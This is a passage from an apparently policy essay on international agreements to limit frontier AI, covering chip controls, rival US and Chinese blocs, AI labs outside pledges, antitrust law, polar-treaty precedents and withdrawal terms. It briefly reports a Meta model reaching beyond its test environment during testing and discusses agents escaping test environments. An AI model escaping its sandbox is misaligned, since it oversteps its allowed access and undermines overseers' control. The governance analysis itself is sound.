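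The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards and could respond if it found the attack unjustified. But its decisions would need agreement from both the United States and China, so either country could probably block a finding against itself. A safer design would require the Council's approval before any use of force and offer the suspected country an inspection first. That would take longer, which matters if a training run is nearly finished, but a mistaken attack could end the agreement.

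### Smuggling and separate supply chains

CFC smuggling became a serious problem in the 1990s, when the chemicals were still legal to make in developing countries but increasingly expensive to buy in rich ones. AI chips are worth far more than CFCs for their size. The draft requires supervision of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

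At the same speed, 1,000 smuggled chips would reach the draft's low limit in about twelve days. They would have cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, which any government could afford. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips but are unsure about those with 1,000. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. Chip denial is therefore much better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing the draft's limit.

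That protection weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, three years from now 1,000 chips could do what takes 27,000 today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, but parties cannot forbid research in a country that has not joined.

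Denying chips to outsiders also gives them a reason to make their own. This matters most if China is outside, because it already has the beginnings of a separate industry. If the United States led an agreement without China, a ban on sales would slow Chinese laboratories at first but guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. China could then supply everyone else the United States had excluded. If China were a party, no country still outside could soon replace the whole supply chain.

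A penalty that relies on scarce chips therefore works only until other suppliers exist. Before then, the parties should bring outsiders into the agreement on terms that will still be attractive when the penalty no longer works.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

In practice, the two countries that would have to lead such a treaty are forming rival groups. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau presented it as a way for trusted partners to cooperate, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026). By October, Pax Silica had 25 signatories.

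China promoted the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026). Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia have joined. Neither group limits how powerful AI may become, but both tie access to technology to membership. An agreement that did limit AI would therefore have to compete with what they offer or work through them.

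Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Qatar may have too. Kazpravda.kz's *Казахстан присоединяется к инициативе Pax Silica для развития AI-инфраструктуры*, a Kazakh news report, lists Qatar among the earlier members of Pax Silica, and Kemelova names Qatar among WAICO's founders. However, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence institute, describes Kazakhstan as the only country to have joined both.

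Kazakhstan has practical reasons to keep both relationships. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because it had to wait for an American export licence. Its main Kazakh-language models build on models that Meta published. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, according to local officials cited in Business Standard. Kazakhstan also wants a say in the rules, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

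According to Business Standard, the State Department's warning against double membership targeted projects that "advance a competing vision for super intelligence". *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service, Азаттык Азия, says Kazakhstan is reportedly under pressure to choose between the two. That pressure is serious because Washington can refuse chip licences.

### Exclusive or open membership

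Washington has a reasonable security argument for exclusive membership, since a partner that works closely with China might pass chips or technical knowledge to Beijing. Exclusivity also makes membership a stronger incentive, because a country that can get the benefits of both groups has little reason to do anything difficult for either.

Beijing presents WAICO as open and inclusive. Its embassy in Washington said that "AI should not be owned by major countries", and it accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly. Openness also suits China because, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard, Beijing needs to win over other countries, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. China has provided grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research laboratory AidData.

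The states in between mostly want to avoid choosing. Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to Indonesia's government, said that her country should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system". Singapore is already in Pax Silica and is considering WAICO. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia chips, and its company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model. These governments get better prices from two suppliers than from one and are less exposed if either cuts them off, as Washington briefly did in June.

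Whether exclusivity helps Washington depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose one country values American membership at 10, Chinese membership at 6 and both at 13. If forced to choose, it will stay with the United States and lose 3. Another country values these at 5, 6 and 9, so it will leave for China. An ultimatum keeps the countries that depend most on American technology and drives away those that Washington most needs to persuade. Over time, it gives the first country a reason to become less dependent.

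An agreement to limit AI would be mistaken to exclude countries by bloc. A host country in WAICO that obeyed a training cap would be less dangerous than an American partner that ignored it. The Montreal Protocol is a better model, because its members restricted trade with non-parties but could exempt any that met the same limits. An AI agreement could likewise base its penalties on conduct, such as hosting a prohibited training run or reselling controlled chips.

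This would also address much of Washington's security concern. Washington could require Kazakhstan to keep advanced chips in declared data centres and let inspectors count them and check who rents them. If any chips went missing, it could stop future deliveries. Kazakhstan could meet those conditions while remaining in WAICO.

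## Laboratories outside an agreement

Trade penalties and chip controls put pressure on governments, but most frontier models come from companies. A laboratory may decline to make a promise its competitors have made, even if its own government supports it. Who can bind the laboratory depends on where it operates and whether it keeps control of its models.

The easiest outside laboratory to bring under the rules is one that has not signed an industry pledge but is in a state that has joined the agreement. When six technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The six companies cannot impose the accord on Microsoft, but Congress could impose its terms by passing a law that covers every company in the United States.

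A laboratory in a state outside an agreement is subject to that state's laws. If the United States adopted a limit alone, it could restrict DeepSeek only by refusing it chips, closing American data centres to it and keeping its products out of the American market. It could not license or inspect the laboratory in China. If China joined an agreement on the limit, it could apply the limit to DeepSeek directly under Chinese law.

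Some developers release *open weights*, the files that make up a model, for anyone to download. A government can forbid the release or require tests beforehand, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards. It can still regulate companies that sell services based on the model, but it can hardly regulate people who run the model on their own computers. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the United States would often be trying to limit a developer that is abroad and gives its models away.

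### What a laboratory gains by ignoring a pause

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that measures AI progress, reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. If all the closed developers stopped for six months and the open ones kept their pace, the open models would catch up after four months and be two months ahead at the end.

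A follower that joined the pause would still be four months behind when it ended. Staying out therefore improves its position by six months, so an offer to join has to be worth at least that much to it.

The leaders can foresee this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Each might also think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If it means this, then unlike a follower that wants to overtake the leaders, it is in the assurance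 game described earlier, and inspection would help more than payment.

The result depends heavily on the size of the lag, and estimates differ. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimates that the lag has been between three and seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On cyber tasks, it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found the gap almost twice as large on the private ones, which would turn a lag of four months into nearly eight.

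| Estimate of the lag | Months behind now | Position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, lowest figure | 3 | 3 months ahead |
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 | 2 months ahead |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | 6–7 | Level, or 1 month behind |
| General capability, adjusted for private tests | Nearly 8 | Nearly 2 months behind |

There are other reasons to think the simple calculation overstates the danger. Epoch AI measured the average gap at 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Followers who gained points at that rate would close less than three-quarters of the gap in six months.

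The calculation also assumes that followers would keep their pace without new work from the leaders to learn from. Some depend on distillation, and all of them can see which methods have worked for the leaders. If losing this help halved their speed, they would gain three months in six and still be one month behind. To catch up in that time, they would need to keep at least two-thirds of their usual pace. The leaders may also have stronger internal models than outsiders can test. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

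But the calculation could also understate the danger. Models already on sale would stay on sale during a pause, so distillation could continue. Researchers and customers might leave for laboratories that had not paused. If AI became able to do most of the work of improving AI, a two-month lead could quickly grow. The closest follower may also be a closed American laboratory that has not signed, and if it started the pause two months behind, it would finish four months ahead.

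Anthropic's unilateral delay of at least six weeks uses up about a third of a four-month lead, although smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the loss, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) pointed out. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's decision.

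### The pledges of 2026

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The statement did not commit their employers to anything.

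Amodei went further on 12 September, when he committed Anthropic to admitting *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a laboratory with about the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the direction of Amodei's plan without promising to admit evaluators. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have since begun work with Anthropic.

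The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Most of the text appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

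Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD, the software company Palantir and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting or were represented there but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese or European developer signed. The non-signatories gave up little, because the accord is not legally enforceable and does not limit the pace of development. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so a signatory could choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

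A laboratory's absence from a pledge is weak evidence that it opposes rules. Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said around the end of that month that "there is no path forward without regulation".

Meta has accepted outside auditing without endorsing a slowdown. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and has described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached beyond its test environment during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its chief scientist signed the July statement, which supports being able to slow down, but someone can hold that position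 and still think a slowdown is unnecessary now. A company can reasonably hold that good controls are enough, but the accord leaves open what that company would do if its auditor disagreed.

Since October, the laboratories have asked for more rules, but Washington has passed none. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

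### What competition law allows

Companies would take a legal risk if they responded by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this group, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

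Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A laboratory that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

The features that make a pause believable also make it look more like a cartel. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) described four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

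| Why a developer pauses | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Public pressure, with no agreement | Little |
| A promise to the other developers | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| A contract with an auditor that all of them share | Lower, though one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A legal duty | Largely none |

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that customers had sued the four companies, accusing them of coordinating to slow development in a way that could harm paying subscribers. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that the case was still in its early stages on 27 October, when the users opposed an attempt by SpaceXAI, Musk's company, to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration.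 The claim may well fail, since several executives can publicly favour a slower pace without having agreed on one, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead takes the legal problem seriously but also opposes a general exemption, because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

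Officials have offered narrower help. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for warnings about threats and weaknesses in AI systems, but not necessarily for agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. American laboratories therefore probably face less antitrust risk when they share information about dangers than when they agree on how to respond.

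### Shared testing and associate status

Members of an agreement could offer an outside laboratory joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists these as raising fewer legal problems than a pause.

If a signatory discovers that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, it should warn every laboratory, because an escape from a non-signatory's computers would do as much harm as one from its own. It could send the full technical report only to laboratories that report their own incidents in return. Non-signatories would then have a reason to contribute, but would still learn of urgent dangers. Foreign laboratories could receive the warnings too, although a detailed account of the weakness might help somebody exploit it.

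The companies that signed the White House Accord could let others attend their regular meetings as associates. An associate would report incidents, accept an outside test of its strongest model and comment on draft standards, but would not vote on them. This might suit Mistral, which has no place in an accord with the American president, or a small developer that cannot afford all four layers of control. Open attendance would also reduce a legal risk. Mondaq advises companies to consider whether a safety arrangement shuts out competitors, and competitors would probably complain of this if six large companies wrote a standard in private.

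Neither offer is likely to win over a laboratory whose main aim is to catch up. Such a laboratory would find better safety tests useful, but it would value six months of progress more.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

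The idea is attractive because a laboratory that loses less by finishing second has less reason to cut corners. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to each of two laboratories and finishing second is worth 10. Skipping a safety test raises a laboratory's chance of winning by ten percentage points, so it gains 9 on average. If the risk of an accident reduces its expected payoff by 7, it skips the test. Now suppose both laboratories promise to help whoever is ahead in exchange for a share of the winnings, so the winner gets 80 and the loser 30. Skipping the test then gains a laboratory only 5 on average, which is less than 7, so it carries out the test.

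OpenAI's promise was much weaker than this. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and the charter offered no fixed payment for stepping aside. It is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound. It has not announced that any rival has met the test, although it now competes with several that describe themselves as safety-conscious. Altman and Brockman now propose a different way of ending a race, through limits on all laboratories.

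A mutual version of OpenAI's promise to stop competing would need an independent judge and an agreed price. OpenAI's promise raised little difficulty under competition law because nobody else was a party to it, but a contract in which two leading companies agreed to stop competing would be easy to challenge. Congress would probably have to authorise such a contract, and if it were willing to do that, it could regulate the laboratories directly.

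### A licensing law for every laboratory

A law would bind Microsoft as firmly as Anthropic without requiring the companies to agree on anything. Amodei now argues that only a legal requirement can ensure that everyone complies. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported his view that one company breaking a voluntary promise is enough to endanger the public.

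Anthropic has also published a more detailed framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers above certain thresholds would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one, which would correct the accord's main weakness. Amodei's November proposals would add risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, so a laboratory could not avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model.

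David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and small companies cannot. The objection has some force. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a laboratory earning $50 billion and a quarter at one earning $200 million. A threshold based on computing power would spare most small developers. But some smaller models may be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards, so a high threshold could exempt dangerous models.

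Sacks also objected that licensing would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei's answer is to combine domestic regulation with tighter export controls, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres and action against distillation, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

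Whether that is enough depends on how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. One of his proposed 90-day waits could use up a quarter to half of that lead, and two in a year could use up half or all of it. The real loss would be smaller, because other research would continue. Still, a much stricter licensing law would need either effective chip controls or a matching Chinese rule, and the US-China dialogue has not produced such a rule.

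For open models, the law would have to apply before release. It could require developers to show that a model is safe even with its safeguards removed. An American law could not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model, but it could forbid American cloud companies from offering models that had not passed this test. That would keep such models out of most businesses but do little to stop a determined criminal.

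Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter article *AI* that the chance of a law may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more than Amodei does, and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). President Trump has warned that strict rules would slow the country down, and he could veto either kind of bill.

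### Conditional access to middle-power markets

Governments without a frontier laboratory could set their own rules. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers require independent audits and pre-release testing as a condition of access to their combined markets. They named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union as possible participants, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggested that these countries prepare a common safety agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

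The certification scheme described earlier would penalise a country for regulating badly. This one would apply to each company, so a laboratory could qualify even if its government refused to regulate. It would also treat signatories and non-signatories of an industry pledge alike. The EU's AI Act already places duties on foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in the European market.

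The size of the market limits what the group can ask. Suppose a laboratory earns 100 in profit, 25 of it from the group's countries. It will accept tests and audits that cost it 5, but not a halt to frontier training that would cost it 60, because leaving the market would cost it only 25. If only the EU took part and accounted for 4 of the profit, the laboratory would refuse even the tests. The countries therefore need to act together, but a government that feared losing access to the best models would be tempted to make a separate deal.

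LaForge and Orr's plan would reach a Chinese company that wanted customers in India or Brazil, which no American licensing law can do. It would have less effect on a developer that gave its models away and earned nothing in those countries. A test before release would also miss a model that a laboratory never sold and used only to build its successor. The group could require audits of internal models as a condition of selling any product, but each laboratory would then have to show its most valuable secrets to auditors approved abroad, and Washington or Beijing might forbid the laboratory to comply.

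## Keeping the arrangement in force as capabilities change

An offer that satisfies an outsider when it signs can stop satisfying it two years later, even if the parties have delivered everything they promised. In the earlier illustration of the participation condition, the value of cooperating and the gain from going alone (g) were both 10. The first four rows below each change one value: g, the access offered (a), the outsider's confidence in the offer (q) or the danger the outsider avoids (r).

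| What happens | Change in the condition | Value of cooperating | Gain from going alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider becomes able to build a frontier model | g rises from 10 to 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Free models improve, so access is worth less | a falls from 5 to 2 | 7.6 | 10 |
| A party cuts off access for a few weeks | q falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| A new government thinks the danger exaggerated | r falls from 3 to 1 | 8 | 10 |
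| All four | | 5 | 14 |

Changes of government are hard to plan for because they can suddenly reverse a policy. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it under a new president and gave notice of withdrawal again four years later, as Finke (2026) recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

Suppose g, the outsider's gain from going alone, has risen to 14, leaving a gap of 4. To close it with access alone, the parties would have to double their offer from 5 units to 10. If the outsider also learned enough from each extra unit to add 0.5 to g, each unit would shrink the gap by only 0.3 instead of 0.8, and the parties would need more than 13 extra units.

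Complete confidence would still add only 1, and the parties would have to keep their promises for years to earn it. A serious accident might quickly change the outsider's view of the danger, but nobody can plan on one. The parties can announce a larger penalty in a day, but a country that has become more capable probably depends on them less, so the same penalty may deter it less.

A mixture is more realistic. With access worth 7, confidence of 0.9 and an expected penalty of 3.7, the outsider's side comes to 14. The parties can also reduce g, for example by relaxing the limit so that the outsider can lawfully do part of what it wanted to do alone.

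These changes take time to negotiate, so the parties should agree in advance on a date for reviewing the offer. The United States did this with Intelsat by promising at the start to renegotiate the terms. An outsider that has outgrown its offer may also want a say in decisions, and two polar treaties show different ways to give it one.

### How ten parties came to protect the central Arctic Ocean

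About 2.8 million square kilometres of the central Arctic Ocean are international waters. Ice covered them all year until recently, and nobody has ever fished there commercially. The surrounding coasts belong to Canada, Denmark (through Greenland), Norway, Russia and the United States. In July 2015 these five states said in the *Declaration Concerning the Prevention of Unregulated High Seas Fishing* that they would let their vessels fish there commercially only under a body that managed the fishery to recognised international standards.

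Molenaar notes in *The Oslo Declaration on High Seas Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean* that the declaration's commitments were political, not legally binding, and applied only to the five signatory states. Trawlers from China or Japan could have taken the fish that the five left alone. The five knew this, and in the declaration they promised a "broader process" that would include commitments by all interested states.

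Iceland, whose economy depends heavily on fishing, still objected to its exclusion. It called in the five ambassadors a week later, as the Government of Iceland's *Due to “5-state consultation” on fishing in the Arctic Ocean* (2015) records. It also said it was "not bound by this declaration", according to AFP's *Iceland protests five nation fishing deal in Arctic* (2015).

The five kept their promise quickly, meeting in Washington in December 2015 with Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Scientists from all but the European Union had already worked with the coastal states' experts in Seattle that April, three months before the declaration, according to NOAA's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. The ten signed a binding treaty in October 2018.

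The newcomers joined as equals. The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada) requires consensus on every question of substance and lets any party declare a question to be one of substance. It could take effect only after all ten parties had ratified it, so each newcomer could hold up the whole agreement. China ratified last, in May 2021, thirteen months after the ninth party.

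According to David Balton, the American diplomat who chaired the negotiations, the distant states gained recognition of their role in the Arctic, and the treaty only postponed commercial fishing until science could show whether it was sustainable (Balton, *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, 2026). Balton is judging his own work, but the ten parties have met every year since 2022 despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine, most recently in Brussels in June 2026.

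The Central Arctic Ocean fishing treaty was easy to accept because it required its members to give up almost nothing. No fleet had to stop fishing, so the gain from acting alone was close to zero. That gain will rise if the ice retreats and fish move north. The parties were supposed to agree on rules for small exploratory catches within three years, by June 2024. They had still not done so shortly before the Brussels meeting, according to WWF-Canada's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean, a source of hope*. The treaty's first term ends in June 2037. It then continues for five years at a time unless one of the ten parties blocks an extension.

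An AI agreement could copy this timing by limiting activities that nobody has started yet. A country with no training run near a proposed cap gives up little by promising to stay below it, but may have to give up far more to keep the same promise three years later. The founders could also invite outsiders' experts to join the technical work before settling the text. This method helps much less with models that companies already sell.

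Joining later is harder. The parties may invite other states with a "real interest", a phrase the treaty does not define. Britain, which the EU had represented until Brexit, asked to join in 2024, and the parties found they had no procedure for answering.

A year later the parties were discussing a Canadian proposal. Applicants would commit to the treaty's aims and rules and describe their scientific contribution, according to the parties' report, *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (CAOFA Conference of the Parties, 2025). The ten parties would then decide by consensus, so any one government could keep Britain out even if Britain met every condition.

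### Earning a vote in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has always had a published test for later entrants. Its twelve original signatories can take part in decisions permanently, whatever they do on the continent. Other members have this right, known as *consultative status*, only while they carry out substantial research there, such as by running a station or sending an expedition. Seventeen of these later entrants have the status, out of 58 parties in total, according to GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*.

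India asked the United Nations to discuss Antarctica in the 1950s, before the treaty existed. It sent its first expedition in 1981 and has been a consultative party since 1983, according to India's Ministry of Earth Sciences. Under the test, India could gain a vote by doing work useful to the other members, although prestige and the hope of finding minerals probably also motivated it.

Malaysia objected to the arrangement itself. In 1982 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN that Antarctica belonged to the whole international community. The test required a polar research programme, which is expensive, so it kept most poor countries out of the decisions. Romania had already complained that the treaty should be open to every state, in a declaration reproduced in *The Antartic Treaty*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

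In 1983 the consultative parties began to let other treaty members attend their meetings, but they kept control. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, defended the treaty in *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, but acknowledged that the parties had made its work more accessible largely because of the criticism. Malaysia decided to join in 2011, hoping to become a consultative party later (The Antarctic Sun, *Growing membership*), but fifteen years later it still has no vote.

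The test has become harder to apply because the existing members must unanimously agree that an applicant has passed. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye applied at the meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 (Ferrada, 2026, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*). In theory, only their scientific capacity should have mattered, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*.

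Ukraine had been blocking Belarus's application, while China and Russia had been blocking Canada's (Daily Maverick, *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, 2026). India argued for admitting all the applicants or none, according to the Ukrainian outlet The Odessa Journal. According to the official summary from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting admitted none of the three applicants and encouraged them to keep trying.

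The Arctic states invited the important outsiders before fixing the rules, whereas Poland, the first new consultative party in Antarctica, was not admitted until 1977. It seems better to invite the few outsiders that could wreck an agreement early. Those that become important later can join by passing a contribution test, provided that the test rewards something harmless, such as testing models for other countries, rather than having a frontier model.

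A different body should judge whether an applicant has passed. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over new members of their agreement, as the Antarctic powers do. An independent panel could still publish its finding within 90 days, and a government that rejected a qualified applicant would have to give its reasons in writing.

### When the limit itself should end

Outsiders also need to know how long the limits will last. A state that expects them to end in two years may prefer to wait, and one that expects them to be permanent may refuse to join. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examined this problem in a paper for a July 2026 workshop. He assumed that NATO's members and China had capped the computing power used to train a model, and that some states outside the agreement were far behind but could still develop frontier AI.

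He surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explained how one dissatisfied state could leave.

Finke then compared possible conditions for raising an AI cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict. A period without accidents is weak evidence that a higher cap would be safe, because systems below the cap may be much safer than those above it.

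His recommendation combines several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A five-year term would give governments time to learn how to relax the restrictions safely. But if the agreement expires unless every government agrees to extend it, the government most eager to race has the strongest bargaining position as the deadline approaches. An automatic extension would be safer if no single government could block it.

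Finke would also let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, mainly as a safeguard against outsiders. In his example, an outside state that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when the work began would be free to train larger models by the time the centre opened. If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

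The draft superintelligence treaty described earlier requires a year's notice instead. The longer period gives more protection to the remaining parties if one decides to race, but less to a party that fears an outsider. A better answer to Finke's scenario may be to let the parties raise the cap together in an emergency. They would stay ahead of the outsider and keep their inspectors in each other's data centres. But they would have to agree within weeks, so individual withdrawal would still be necessary as a last resort.

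### What North Korea kept when it left

North Korea is the only state that has used the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice (not the six that Finke gives) and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors had found signs that it was hiding plutonium, and suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

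In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed it had to wait only one more day because it had served the rest of its notice ten years earlier. Many governments still do not accept the withdrawal as lawful.

The legal argument made little practical difference. North Korea had expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and it kept its reactor, plutonium and trained scientists. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The other members had a rule about how to leave but had not agreed how to respond to a state that left with the means to build a bomb.

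Exit terms for an AI agreement should therefore settle at least these points in advance:

- A state that suspends its notice starts again from the first day if it later decides to leave.
- Inspectors keep their access until the notice ends, and expelling them counts as a breach.
- A state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member.
- Chips and other equipment supplied under the agreement go back, or stay under inspection.
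- The parties name the penalties for leaving and start applying them on the day the notice ends.

Chips, copied models and knowledge are the goods an AI agreement can offer that most resemble North Korea's plutonium. A promise to return chips is weak protection, because a government that believes its survival is at stake is very unlikely to ship them back.

A stronger measure would be chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme that could include such licences. A separate processor inside the chip's sealed case would produce verifiable reports on how the chip is working and could enforce rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a flaw in the licensing to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

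Longer licences would make buyers feel safer but give a departing state more time to use the chips. The parties could also deliver chips in instalments, so that a departing state never holds many more than the remaining parties can tolerate losing.

### Detecting a breach and responding in time

Exit terms do nothing about a government that stays in the agreement and cheats, or an outsider that secretly breaks a promise. Fast detection can help, because much of the gain from defection comes from being ahead of everyone else.

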